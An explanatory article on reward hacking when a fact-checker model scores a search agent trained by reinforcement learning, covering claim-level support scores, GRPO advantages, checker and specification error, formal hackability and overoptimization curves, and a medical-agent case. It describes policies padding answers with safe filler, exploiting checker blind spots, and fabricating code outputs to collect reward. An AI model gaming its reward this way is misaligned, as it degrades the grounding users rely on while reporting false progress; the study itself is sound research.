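# Reward hacking when a learned fact-checker serves as the process reward for a search agent

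## What does a fact-checker reward when a search agent is trained?

A search agent is a language model that writes a query, reads the passages a search engine returns, and searches again if it needs to before writing a reply. Answering from retrieved text is known more generally as retrieval-augmented generation. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The scoring rule can be a second model, a fact-checker, which labels each statement in the reply according to whether the retrieved passages support it. The aim is grounding, which means that a fair reading of the evidence supports the relevant statements in the answer. The danger is reward hacking, in which the fact-checker's score rises during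 training while grounding gets worse or doesn't improve.

The model being trained is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next piece of text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the searches, passages, checks and answer. The literature has several names for the fact-checker, including "verifier" and "judge", but "checker" is the plainest.

### One question, one rollout

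Suppose someone asks a search agent which river flows through Marie Curie's birthplace. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes out its reasoning and, whenever it lacks a fact, writes a search query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the surrounding software sends the query to a search engine, pastes the results into the text and lets the policy continue writing. This repeats until the policy gives a final answer or reaches its limit on actions.

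For the Curie question, the query "Marie Curie birthplace" returns a passage that gives her birthplace as Warsaw and her birth year as 1867. The query "Warsaw river" returns a passage that places Warsaw on the Vistula. The policy then drafts a reply stating that the river is the Vistula, because Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes, was born in Warsaw in 1876, and Warsaw lies on the Vistula. The answer is right, but the reply swaps two digits in the birth year and mentions Nobel Prizes that appear in neither passage.

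### From a draft to verdicts

A single verdict on that draft would be useless, since part of it follows from the passages and part of it does not. The usual remedy comes from evaluation, not training. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, broke machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and counted how many of them Wikipedia supported. For an answer $y$ with a set of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

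$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C].$$

Splitting sentences into claims matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in that study combined supported and unsupported information. The Curie draft yields four claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1876, she won two Nobel Prizes, and Warsaw lies on the Vistula. An extractor that split only at full stops would treat the whole draft as one claim, and the wrong birth year would share a label with three true statements.

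Min and colleagues acknowledge that the fraction gives every fact equal weight and measures precision without recall, so a model that says less can score higher. Their human annotators could also set a fact aside as irrelevant, while their automatic version could only label it true or false. These limitations are minor in a benchmark but become more serious once a model is trained to raise the score.

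The fact-checker then gives each claim a verdict. This task is a form of natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The standard is what an ordinary reader would conclude, which is looser than logical proof. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the Stanford corpus of over 500,000 labelled sentence pairs, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example from it. The premise is that a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down aeroplane. This entails that the person is outdoors on a horse, contradicts the hypothesis that the person is in a diner ordering an omelette, and is neutral on whether the person is training the horse for a competition.

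For a search agent, the retrieved passages are the premise and each claim is a hypothesis. The claims about Warsaw and the Vistula are entailed, and the claim that gives 1876 is contradicted. The claim about the Nobel Prizes is neutral, although Curie did win two. The fact-checker compares each claim only with the passages, so a true claim can be unsupported, and a false claim can be supported if the passage is wrong.

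Checkers reach these verdicts in one of three ways. The first uses a trained classifier, a small network that outputs a probability for each label. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses a 110-million-parameter classifier that labels 84.1% of held-out clinical sentence pairs correctly. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a 770-million-parameter checker that matches GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost.

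Label-probability scoring uses a general language model without generating text. The software gives the model the passage and the claim, then compares the probabilities of each label word coming next. Min and colleagues' automatic scorer did this with "True" and "False" where it had access to the probabilities. If the model tends to give one label word a higher probability regardless of the passage, the verdict is biased towards that label.

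The third kind of checker, a prompted language model, reads instructions and writes a verdict, and it can extract the claims in the same call. The wording of the instructions becomes part of the reward. For example, Ji and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o-mini penalised neutral verdicts. The choice among the three kinds matters a good deal in practice, as they found in a medical experiment with four checkers.

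### From verdicts to an update

The simplest way to turn the verdicts into one number is the support rate, the fraction of claims that the checker labels as entailed, which is 2/4 for the Curie draft. Ji and colleagues instead averaged scores of +1 for an entailed claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. If the checker is fully confident in every verdict, the draft earns (1 + 1 + 0 − 1.5)/4 = 0.125. Their system uses this average to scale a separate reward for correctness, so a well-supported wrong answer gains little.

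A score of 0.125 means nothing by itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, gives it meaning by comparison. The policy attempts the same question several times, and each rollout $i$ with reward $R_i$ receives an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Training then raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative, within limits that keep each step small and the policy close to its starting point. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages from this update, so it acts only on words that the policy wrote itself.

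Suppose four rollouts for the Curie question all answer "the Vistula". One is the draft above. The second finds a passage about Curie's hopes of a university post in Kraków, mistakes Kraków for her birthplace, searches again and correctly finds that Kraków lies on the Vistula. The third makes only the two claims it needs, and retrieved passages support both. The fourth makes the same two claims without searching, so no passage supports them.

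| Rollout | Answer match | Support rate | Advantage | Weighted score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, wrong year, stray claim | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.72 |
| Kraków | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.24 |
| Warsaw, two supported claims | 1 | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| No search | 1 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.04 |

If the reward were the answer match alone, all four rewards would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the group would change nothing. The checker's scores separate the rollouts, and the well-grounded one scores highest under either rule. But even though all the checker's verdicts are correct, the weighted rule encourages the rollout that puts Curie's birth in the wrong city and discourages the one that found the right city, because it penalizes a contradicted year more than an unsupported birthplace.

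Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is therefore strongest when half the attempts are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Using a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they estimated that 44% of groups produce no update when each group has eight attempts.

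When rewards are fractions, the division also has the unwelcome effect of magnifying small differences. The group (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51) produces the same advantages as (0, 0, 0, 1), namely −0.58 three times and +1.73 once, so a gap of 0.01 pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 1. Such small gaps arise easily when the score includes the checker's confidence. Four rollouts with identical verdicts can receive different rewards only because the checker's confidence was 98% for three and 99% for the other.

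Evidence that dividing by the spread of rewards within a group matters comes from outside search. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics with exact 0/1 rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a bound consistent with this, under which the noise in the update grows as the spread shrinks. In training on recommendation lists, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that an item named by one person out of 40 can earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run with such rewards diverged, but another with an added control on length trained normally. The paper treats this magnification of small gaps as a worst case, which seems right for checkers too. The division does harm when small gaps are mostly noise,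 and whether they are depends on the checker.

### What a correct answer leaves out

Search-R1 uses an outcome reward instead of a fact-checker. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues avoided learned reward models, citing the resources these models require and the sensitivity of language models to the form of the reward in large-scale training. With this simple reward, a 7-billion-parameter model improved by 41% over a range of retrieval baselines.

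Exact match is a problem because it gives full reward to the Kraków rollout and to the one that never searched. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *RAG-Gym* that a badly written query can still end in a correct answer when the model fills the gap from its own memory. Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *ProRAG*, use the term "process hallucinations" for cases where flawed reasoning or redundant retrieval leads to the right answer and training reinforces those steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, describe the opposite mistake, in which an error late in a rollout lowers the reward for good early steps. They add that feedback given only at the end is sparse and slow to learn from.

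None of this proves that outcome reward gives worse answers. Zhang and colleagues reported that their method, ReasonRAG, beat Search-R1 after training on about 5,000 questions, compared with 90,000 for Search-R1. But when Wang and colleagues compared the two on the same base model, Search-R1 had a higher average F1 (word overlap with the reference answer), at 46.7 against 42.3. The stronger argument for checking the steps in a rollout is that people often need the evidence as well as the answer, as a doctor does when reading a generated summary of the literature.

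### Three things called process reward

A process reward scores parts of the rollout, not only its final answer. Researchers have built process rewards that behave quite differently from one another.

Some methods give credit to single steps. In the step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a scorer rates every reasoning step, and each word's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and all later ones, so a good first step can get more credit than a bad last one. These ratings are hard to obtain. ReasonRAG takes a partial rollout, lets the model finish it several times, and rates the steps so far by how often and how quickly those completions reach the reference answer. It then trains on pairs of better and worse steps instead of using GRPO. This method finds useful steps without checking any evidence, so a search that leads to Kraków would rate well because completions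 from there still end in "the Vistula".

Wang and colleagues saw this weakness in values derived from outcomes. They had GPT-4o compare the logic of alternative steps taken from the same point and trained a scorer on 8,255 such pairs. They then added the scorer's step-level advantage to the ordinary outcome advantage.

HiPRAG, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also judges individual steps but combines the results into a single bonus for the rollout. To test whether a search was necessary, the system gives the policy the query as a question to answer without searching. If the policy gives the same answer, the search was unnecessary. For steps without a search, an external model looks for errors that a search might have prevented. The share of good steps determines the bonus, which is given only if the final answer and the format are right. Unnecessary searches fell from over 27% in earlier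 systems to 2.3%. Avoiding unnecessary searches is a different goal from grounding, and the two can conflict. Most language models can name Curie's birthplace without searching, so HiPRAG would mark the first query in the example as unnecessary, but a checker that reads only retrieved passages cannot support the Warsaw claim without that query.

A claim score, such as the verdict on "her birth year is 1876", applies to a few words of the answer. It doesn't show which query went wrong, or whether any did. In principle, training could use each verdict to reward or penalize the words that state the claim.

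Checker-based systems can instead average the verdicts and apply the result to the whole rollout. Ji and colleagues describe their reward as a per-step signal, but their formula computes one number per rollout and gives every word in it the same advantage. In the weighted column of the table, the sensible query "Marie Curie birthplace" receives −0.72, the same as the wrong year. The reward draws on intermediate evidence but still assigns the same blame to every step, which is also the complaint about outcome reward. EvidenceRL and VERITAS, two other systems that reward evidence support, raise the question of whether such a signal changes how an agent uses what it finds.

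### Reward hacking and ordinary error

Reward hacking means that the reward used in training rises while performance on the intended objective stagnates or falls. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training favours whatever scores above the group average, which may include behaviour that has little to do with the goal.

*Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) describes an agent whose reports needed good evidence as well as a correct conclusion, so its training included rewards beyond correctness. One of these is the share of search queries that contain AND or OR, which is meant to encourage well-constructed searches. An agent could earn the full reward by putting AND in every query, even when it doesn't improve the search. The paper does not report that this happened, but the reward would not prevent it.

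Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5% of unsupported claims. If those errors fall at random, such as missing an occasional 1876 written for 1867, they add noise to the advantages and largely cancel over many groups. If they cluster on a kind of sentence that the policy can produce at will, such as vague ones, then rollouts full of vague sentences score above average and the policy writes more of them. The checker has not changed, but its error rate on the text it now receives may be far above 5%. Real checkers also err unevenly. Min and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's errors as a fact-checker came from passing unsupported facts, the kind of error that raises the policy's reward.

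The agent can also hack the reward when every verdict is correct. If the agent in the example ran one more search, on Curie's prizes, the Nobel claim would change from neutral to entailed and the support rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. The reply would be no better, because the question was about a river. This is a specification error, and a more accurate checker would not remove it because the reward measures the wrong target.

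Hacking is defined by a trend, so a single rollout cannot show whether it has occurred. Detecting it requires tracking two things during training: the reward, and a measure of the objective that was not used to compute the reward. Wang and colleagues come close to providing this evidence for their learned step scorer. Average F1 rose from 46.7 without the scorer to 49.2 when its advantage had a weight of 0.3, but fell to 46.8 at a weight of 0.9. They suspect that the policy had begun to fit the scorer's errors. The drop in F1 is consistent with hacking, but confirming it would also require showing that the scorer's ratings rose as the answers got worse.

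## Why can the checker's score rise while grounding does not?

The extra search on Curie's prizes raised the support rate without improving the answer, even though every verdict was correct. The support rate would have risen by the same amount if the checker had wrongly passed the birth year of 1876. The two cases look identical in a training log but need different remedies.

Write $\hat s$ for the checker's score, $s$ for the score that correct verdicts would produce, and $g$ for how well grounded the reply is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

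$$\hat s-g=(\hat s-s)+(s-g).$$

The difference $\hat s-s$ is checker error, which comes from wrong verdicts, and $s-g$ is specification error. A perfect checker would reduce checker error to zero without changing specification error.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) groups both under "proxy error", where a proxy is the measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue for separating them. Their evidence comes from rubric grading, where a model marks a reply against a list of criteria. In one experiment on medical questions, training against a weak judge raised the share of wrong verdicts among newly credited criteria from 39% to 65%. Training against a strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that worked without the rubric still preferred the model from before training on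 78.4% of prompts.

A gap between score and grounding does harm when the checker scores the worse of two replies higher, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures as "selection error". Wahi gives an example of a harmless gap, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks every reply correctly, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant cancels out.

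### What support leaves out

The checker judges only whether a text supports a claim. Readers want at least five other things from a grounded answer, and even a perfect checker would not measure them.

A claim can match a retrieved passage and still be false, because the passage itself can be wrong. Min and colleagues occasionally found errors even in Wikipedia. One article said a film had won its director "various" debut awards, while a table listed only one. An agent that searches the open web will find less reliable pages, and its choice of query affects which ones it finds.

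Relevance is missing too. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, a product that answers from search results, often copied those results into a biography even when they had little to do with the person. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, take this to its limit with a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. It would be useless, and it would score very high on both precision and detail. (Their own setting is long answers that the policy writes without searching, while the checker looks up evidence on the web.)

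Completeness is hard to add to the score because nobody can list every relevant fact for an open question. Chen and colleagues point out that a response with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as a response with fifty, and is much easier to produce. For the Curie question, the reply "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" has a support rate of 1.00, even though it omits the fact that Curie was born in Warsaw.

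The checker's score can also rise without better grounding when sources are not independent. Min and colleagues' definition assumes that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. This is reasonable for Wikipedia biographies but much less so for the web. If four sites copied the year 1876 from one mistaken page, an agent could retrieve four passages that support the wrong year and no independent evidence for it. If a fifth site gives 1867, a checker that tests only whether some passage entails the claim will still pass 1876.

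Finally, a supported answer may not have come from the evidence. A policy can decide on the Vistula from memory and then search for "Warsaw Vistula" to find a passage that supports it. The checker gives the same verdicts as it would if the policy had taken its answer from the passage. The difference would matter only on a question where the policy's memory was wrong.

### How the average steers the policy

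The rule that turns verdicts into one number decides which of these gaps is profitable. Take the plain support rate $F/T$, where $F$ of a reply's $T$ claims have support, and suppose the policy could add one more claim whose chance of support is $p$. The expected change in the score is

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1}-\frac{F}{T}=\frac{pT-F}{T(T+1)},$$

which is positive only if $p>F/T$. So a further claim pays only if it is safer than the average of the claims already there. As training raises the average, the bar rises with it, and claims that used to help start to hurt.

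Chen and colleagues use a slightly different term, $F/(T+1)$. They add the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when a reply contains no claims, but it also changes the incentive. The same algebra gives

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}-\frac{F}{T+1}=\frac{p(T+1)-F}{(T+1)(T+2)},$$

so the threshold becomes $F/(T+1)$. This is always below 1, because $F$ cannot exceed $T$. A claim that is certain to have support therefore always pays, however little it has to do with the question. A reply with ten supported claims out of ten scores 10/11, and one piece of safe filler lifts it to 11/12.

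Suppose the policy can make five relevant claims, whose probabilities of being supported are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and it writes them in that order.

| Claims written | Expected $F/T$ | Expected $F/(T+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.647 |
| 3 | 0.947 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 0.808 | 0.673 |

The highest-scoring reply contains one claim under the plain mean and three under the smoothed mean, but filler can undo this improvement. With ten certain but irrelevant claims added, the three-claim reply scores 0.917, and dropping the relevant claim at 0.90 raises that to 0.918. Before the filler was added, including that claim increased the score, so padding can displace relevant claims as well as dilute them by raising the threshold a claim must meet to increase the score.

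These gains are tiny, but GRPO can magnify them because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. Chen and colleagues used a variant without the division. When they trained on this term alone, the number of supported claims still rose, and some of the added facts were off topic.

Other formulas set different thresholds for adding a claim. Chen and colleagues also tried a bonus for detail, $\lambda\log(1+F)$. For a reply with ten supported claims out of ten, a weight of $\lambda=0.1$ lowers the threshold from 0.91 to about 0.82, so the policy gains by writing riskier claims. With the weights of +1, 0 and −1.5 from the medical system described earlier, a reply with one entailed and one contradicted claim averages −0.25. Adding a claim that no passage supports or contradicts raises the average to −0.17.

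Some of this pressure is useful, because a designer wants the policy to drop a doubtful birth year. But the formula includes only the chance of support, so it doesn't distinguish a doubtful claim that the answer needs from a doubtful aside.

### How training finds the checker's mistakes

So far every verdict has been correct. Now suppose the passages support 70% of a policy's claims, and the checker accepts 90% of the supported claims and 5% of the unsupported ones. It then accepts 0.63 + 0.015 = 64.5% of all claims, and only about 2% of those lack support.

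Training then shifts the policy towards a style that the checker often misjudges, perhaps vague sentences that share many words with the passage. The passages support only 20% of the claims written in this style, and the checker accepts 60% of the unsupported ones.

| | Original style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with real support | 70% | 20% |
| Supported claims accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 5% | 60% |
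| Checker's support rate | 64.5% | 66% |
| Accepted claims that lack support | 2% | 73% |
| Checker's accuracy | 91.5% | 50% |

The reward has risen by 1.5 points while real support has fallen by 50 points. The checker would still be 91.5% accurate on a test in the original style.

The error rates have to move for this to happen. Gupta and Joshi write $\rho^+$ for the rate at which a checker accepts what it should reject and $\rho^-$ for the rate at which it rejects what it should accept. If a share $s$ of claims has real support, the checker's support rate is

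$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,s.$$

With fixed error rates that sum to less than 1, the checker's expected score rises only when $s$ rises. Random errors therefore weaken the learning signal without reversing it. The score can rise without more real support only when the error rates depend on something the policy can change, such as its phrasing.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on arithmetic problems, where they knew every correct answer and could plant errors in the checker. Random errors slowed training but mostly left final accuracy about the same. Errors that made the checker accept a particular kind of wrong answer did lasting damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50. From then on, almost every rollout earned full reward, and learning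 stalled.

Two other planted errors made the checker accept any output that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy with a clean checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" guaranteed the reward, and 0.6% when "python" did. The model put "Certainly" at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy fell much further with "python" because the model wrote code that was never run, made up an output and gave that as the answer.

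The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how much it harmed the trained model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses that the checker accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training than the two-sided one but produced a worse model, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the policy steadily towards over- or underestimates.

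A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a flaw in its checker. In the same experiments, trigger phrases that were rare at the start and accompanied wrong answers became even rarer and did no harm. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of programming tasks with leaky tests, which accept some incorrect programs. The leaks inflated the training reward, but the share of false passes did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it often enough. With a fact-checker, vague or hedged sentences are probably common enough, since language models write them without any encouragement.

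High accuracy on held-out data therefore does not guarantee that a checker will stay accurate during training. Suppose a checker is always wrong about one style of sentence, and that style makes up 0.1% of its test set. These errors lower its measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but if the policy comes to write only in that style, the checker is wrong every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of learned checkers for robots, notes that a margin of error calibrated on held-out attempts holds only while later attempts come from the same distribution, which training changes. A search agent can change both of the checker's inputs, because it writes the claims and chooses the queries that retrieve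 the passages.

Few studies have measured this drift directly. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That comparison involved no reinforcement learning, and they note that nobody has directly measured how much static tests understate exploitable errors during training.

The effect can also occur without any change to a model's weights. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the rate at which explanations passed an AI judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change.

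### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The Curie rollouts contain such a pair. The weighted score put the rollout with the wrong birthplace above the one with the wrong year, and a designer who cares more about the birthplace would reverse them.

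In their example of a cleaning robot, the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (worth 1 to the owner) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). Leaving rooms out is harmless only if together they are worth no more than any single room the proxy includes.

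The result is much stricter for richer sets of policies. If the set contains every slight variation on some policy, an unhackable pair must either rank all the policies identically or include a reward that is the same for every policy. The argument is easiest to follow when a policy can toss a coin at the start to decide which course to follow. A biased coin can then choose between the best policy and the worst one, and changing its bias moves both rewards smoothly from lowest to highest. For any other policy, one bias matches its proxy reward and one matches its true reward. If those biases differ, a coin with a bias halfway between them earns more than the policy on one reward and less on the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, the two biases must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards give the same ranking.

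This argument fails for a finite list of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist. Language models fall between the two cases. A network can vary continuously, but it has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot realise every slight variation and the strict theorem does not directly cover it. The theorem still shows that simplifying the objective does not, in general, guarantee a safe proxy.

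The fact that a proxy is hackable doesn't show that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and their definition also counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from a proxy's hackability whether the policy trained on it is beneficial or harmful.

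*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the policy's level. Suppose an agent's grounding rises from 60% to 75% during training, then falls to 65% while the checker's score keeps climbing. The agent has not hacked the reward by this definition, since its grounding is still better than at the start, but the fall from 75% counts as hacking under the definition given earlier. The looser definition is reasonable for deciding whether to deploy the agent, but it would not show when training should have stopped.

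### How far can a policy be pushed?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score falls when a policy is optimised too far against a proxy. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's preferences between pairs of replies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

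They tracked the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy's own score keeps rising. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

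Their explanation matches the calculation with the two styles of claim. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, a fixed fraction of every proxy gain would be real:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy producing text outside the range the proxy had learned to judge.

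Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and more training data also helped. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out data were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. This gives some support for relying on held-out tests, but these proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels, so it is much less clear that the result would hold when comparing a small classifier with a prompted language model.

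*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for this curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how much true reward a policy loses when it optimises an imperfect proxy, which it offers as an explanation of the fall. True reward does not always rise and then fall, however. Wahi notes work on selecting among sampled replies in which an imperfect proxy could also make it improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover.

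Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to push for a given amount of data. In an idealised model where true rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, the bound stops rising, and more optimisation risks only exploiting the proxy. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence, and doubling the achievable gain takes roughly the fourth power of $M$. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score followed the predicted curve closely ($R^2$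 of 0.992 for the smallest proxy). These experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that they treat the gold model's labels as the truth, so their curves measure the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want. For a fact-checker, the equivalent of the gold score would be a set of flawless verdicts on whether claims are supported. A policy that padded its replies with true, well-supported but irrelevant claims would score well on both the proxy and the gold measure, so the two curves would rise together.

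## What happened when a medical search agent was trained against four fact-checkers?

Ji and colleagues trained a search agent on medical questions, whereas the scaling curves and the experiments with planted errors involved no searching. They trained it once with each of four fact-checkers and kept the policy, the search engine and the reward weights the same. One checker gave almost every claim the same label, so the policy learned nothing from its verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the policy learned to write very short answers, to stop searching and to answer English questions in Chinese. Ji and colleagues concluded that a checker with a moderate signal trains a better agent than one with a strong signal. The failures are instructive, but the results provide little support for that conclusion.

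### The agent and its checkers

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It could search an index of 26 million medical passages, mostly PubMed abstracts, and each search returned the five best matches. It could also send a draft to the checker and read the verdicts before answering. Training used GRPO on 1,513 questions and took about two hours per run on two H100 chips.

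The checkers differed in how they split an answer into claims and how they judged each claim. Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, used label-probability scoring. PubMedBERT was the small classifier trained on clinical sentence pairs. The hybrid used GPT-4o-mini to extract claims and Meditron to judge them, and the last checker used GPT-4o-mini for both steps.

| Checker | Claims come from | Support rate | BERTScore | F1 |
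|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | Splitting at sentences | 0% | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Classifier | Splitting at sentences | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |
| Untrained policy | – | – | 0.538 | 0.191 |

BERTScore measures how similar an answer is to a physician's reference answer. It compares a language model's numerical representations of the words, so a paraphrase earns credit that it would not earn under F1.

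The scores cover 1,479 test questions, 1,392 from three outside collections and 87 from the same sources as the training data. The averages weight the four sets equally, so each of the 87 questions counts almost eight times as much as one of the 674 in the largest set.

### What the reward paid for

For each rollout the reward was

$$R=r_{\text{base}}(1+\alpha\varphi)+P_{\text{fmt}}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the weighted claim score from the Curie example (+1, 0 or −1.5 per claim), and $\alpha$ was 1 in the main runs. The penalty $P_{\text{fmt}}$ is −0.5 if the answer lacks its markers, −0.3 if it is shorter than 50 characters, and otherwise 0. The base reward combines exact match, F1 and a format score in the proportions 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, which after scaling to a total of 1 gives

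$$r_{\text{base}}=0.583\,\text{EM}+0.25\,\text{F1}+0.167\,\text{Fmt}.$$

The format score depends only on length. Any answer under 20 characters gets 0.5, and the score then rises linearly to 1 at 80 characters.

Ji and colleagues write that the multiplier "cannot turn a wrong answer positive", but the format score already gives some wrong answers a positive reward. A wrong answer of 80 characters that shares no words with the reference has a base reward of 0.167, and the multiplier doubles that to 0.333 if the passages support its claims.

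The reward for length is large relative to what good answers earn, because they can almost never get close to the maximum of 2. The model's answers were 200–400 characters long and the references more than 500, so an exact match is nearly impossible for a free-text answer. With an F1 of 0.2, which is typical here, the base reward is 0.217, and 0.167 of it comes from length alone.

The formula also favours answers that make few claims. Suppose one answer makes eight claims, and the passages support six, contradict one, and neither support nor contradict the other. A second answer makes one supported claim, and a third makes one supported claim that is irrelevant to the question. All three are at least 80 characters long, and the checker judges every claim correctly and with full confidence.

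| Answer | F1 | $r_{\text{base}}$ | $\varphi$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight claims | 0.25 | 0.229 | 0.563 | 0.358 |
| One relevant claim | 0.10 | 0.192 | 1 | 0.383 |
| One irrelevant claim | 0 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.333 |

The eight-claim answer would score highest without the checker, but with it the single safe claim scores highest and the irrelevant one is close behind. If the passages had also supported the open claim, the long answer would have earned 0.387 and narrowly stayed first. So a policy that can write eight claims with one error has to get everything else right to do as well as a policy that writes one sentence.

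### When every verdict is neutral

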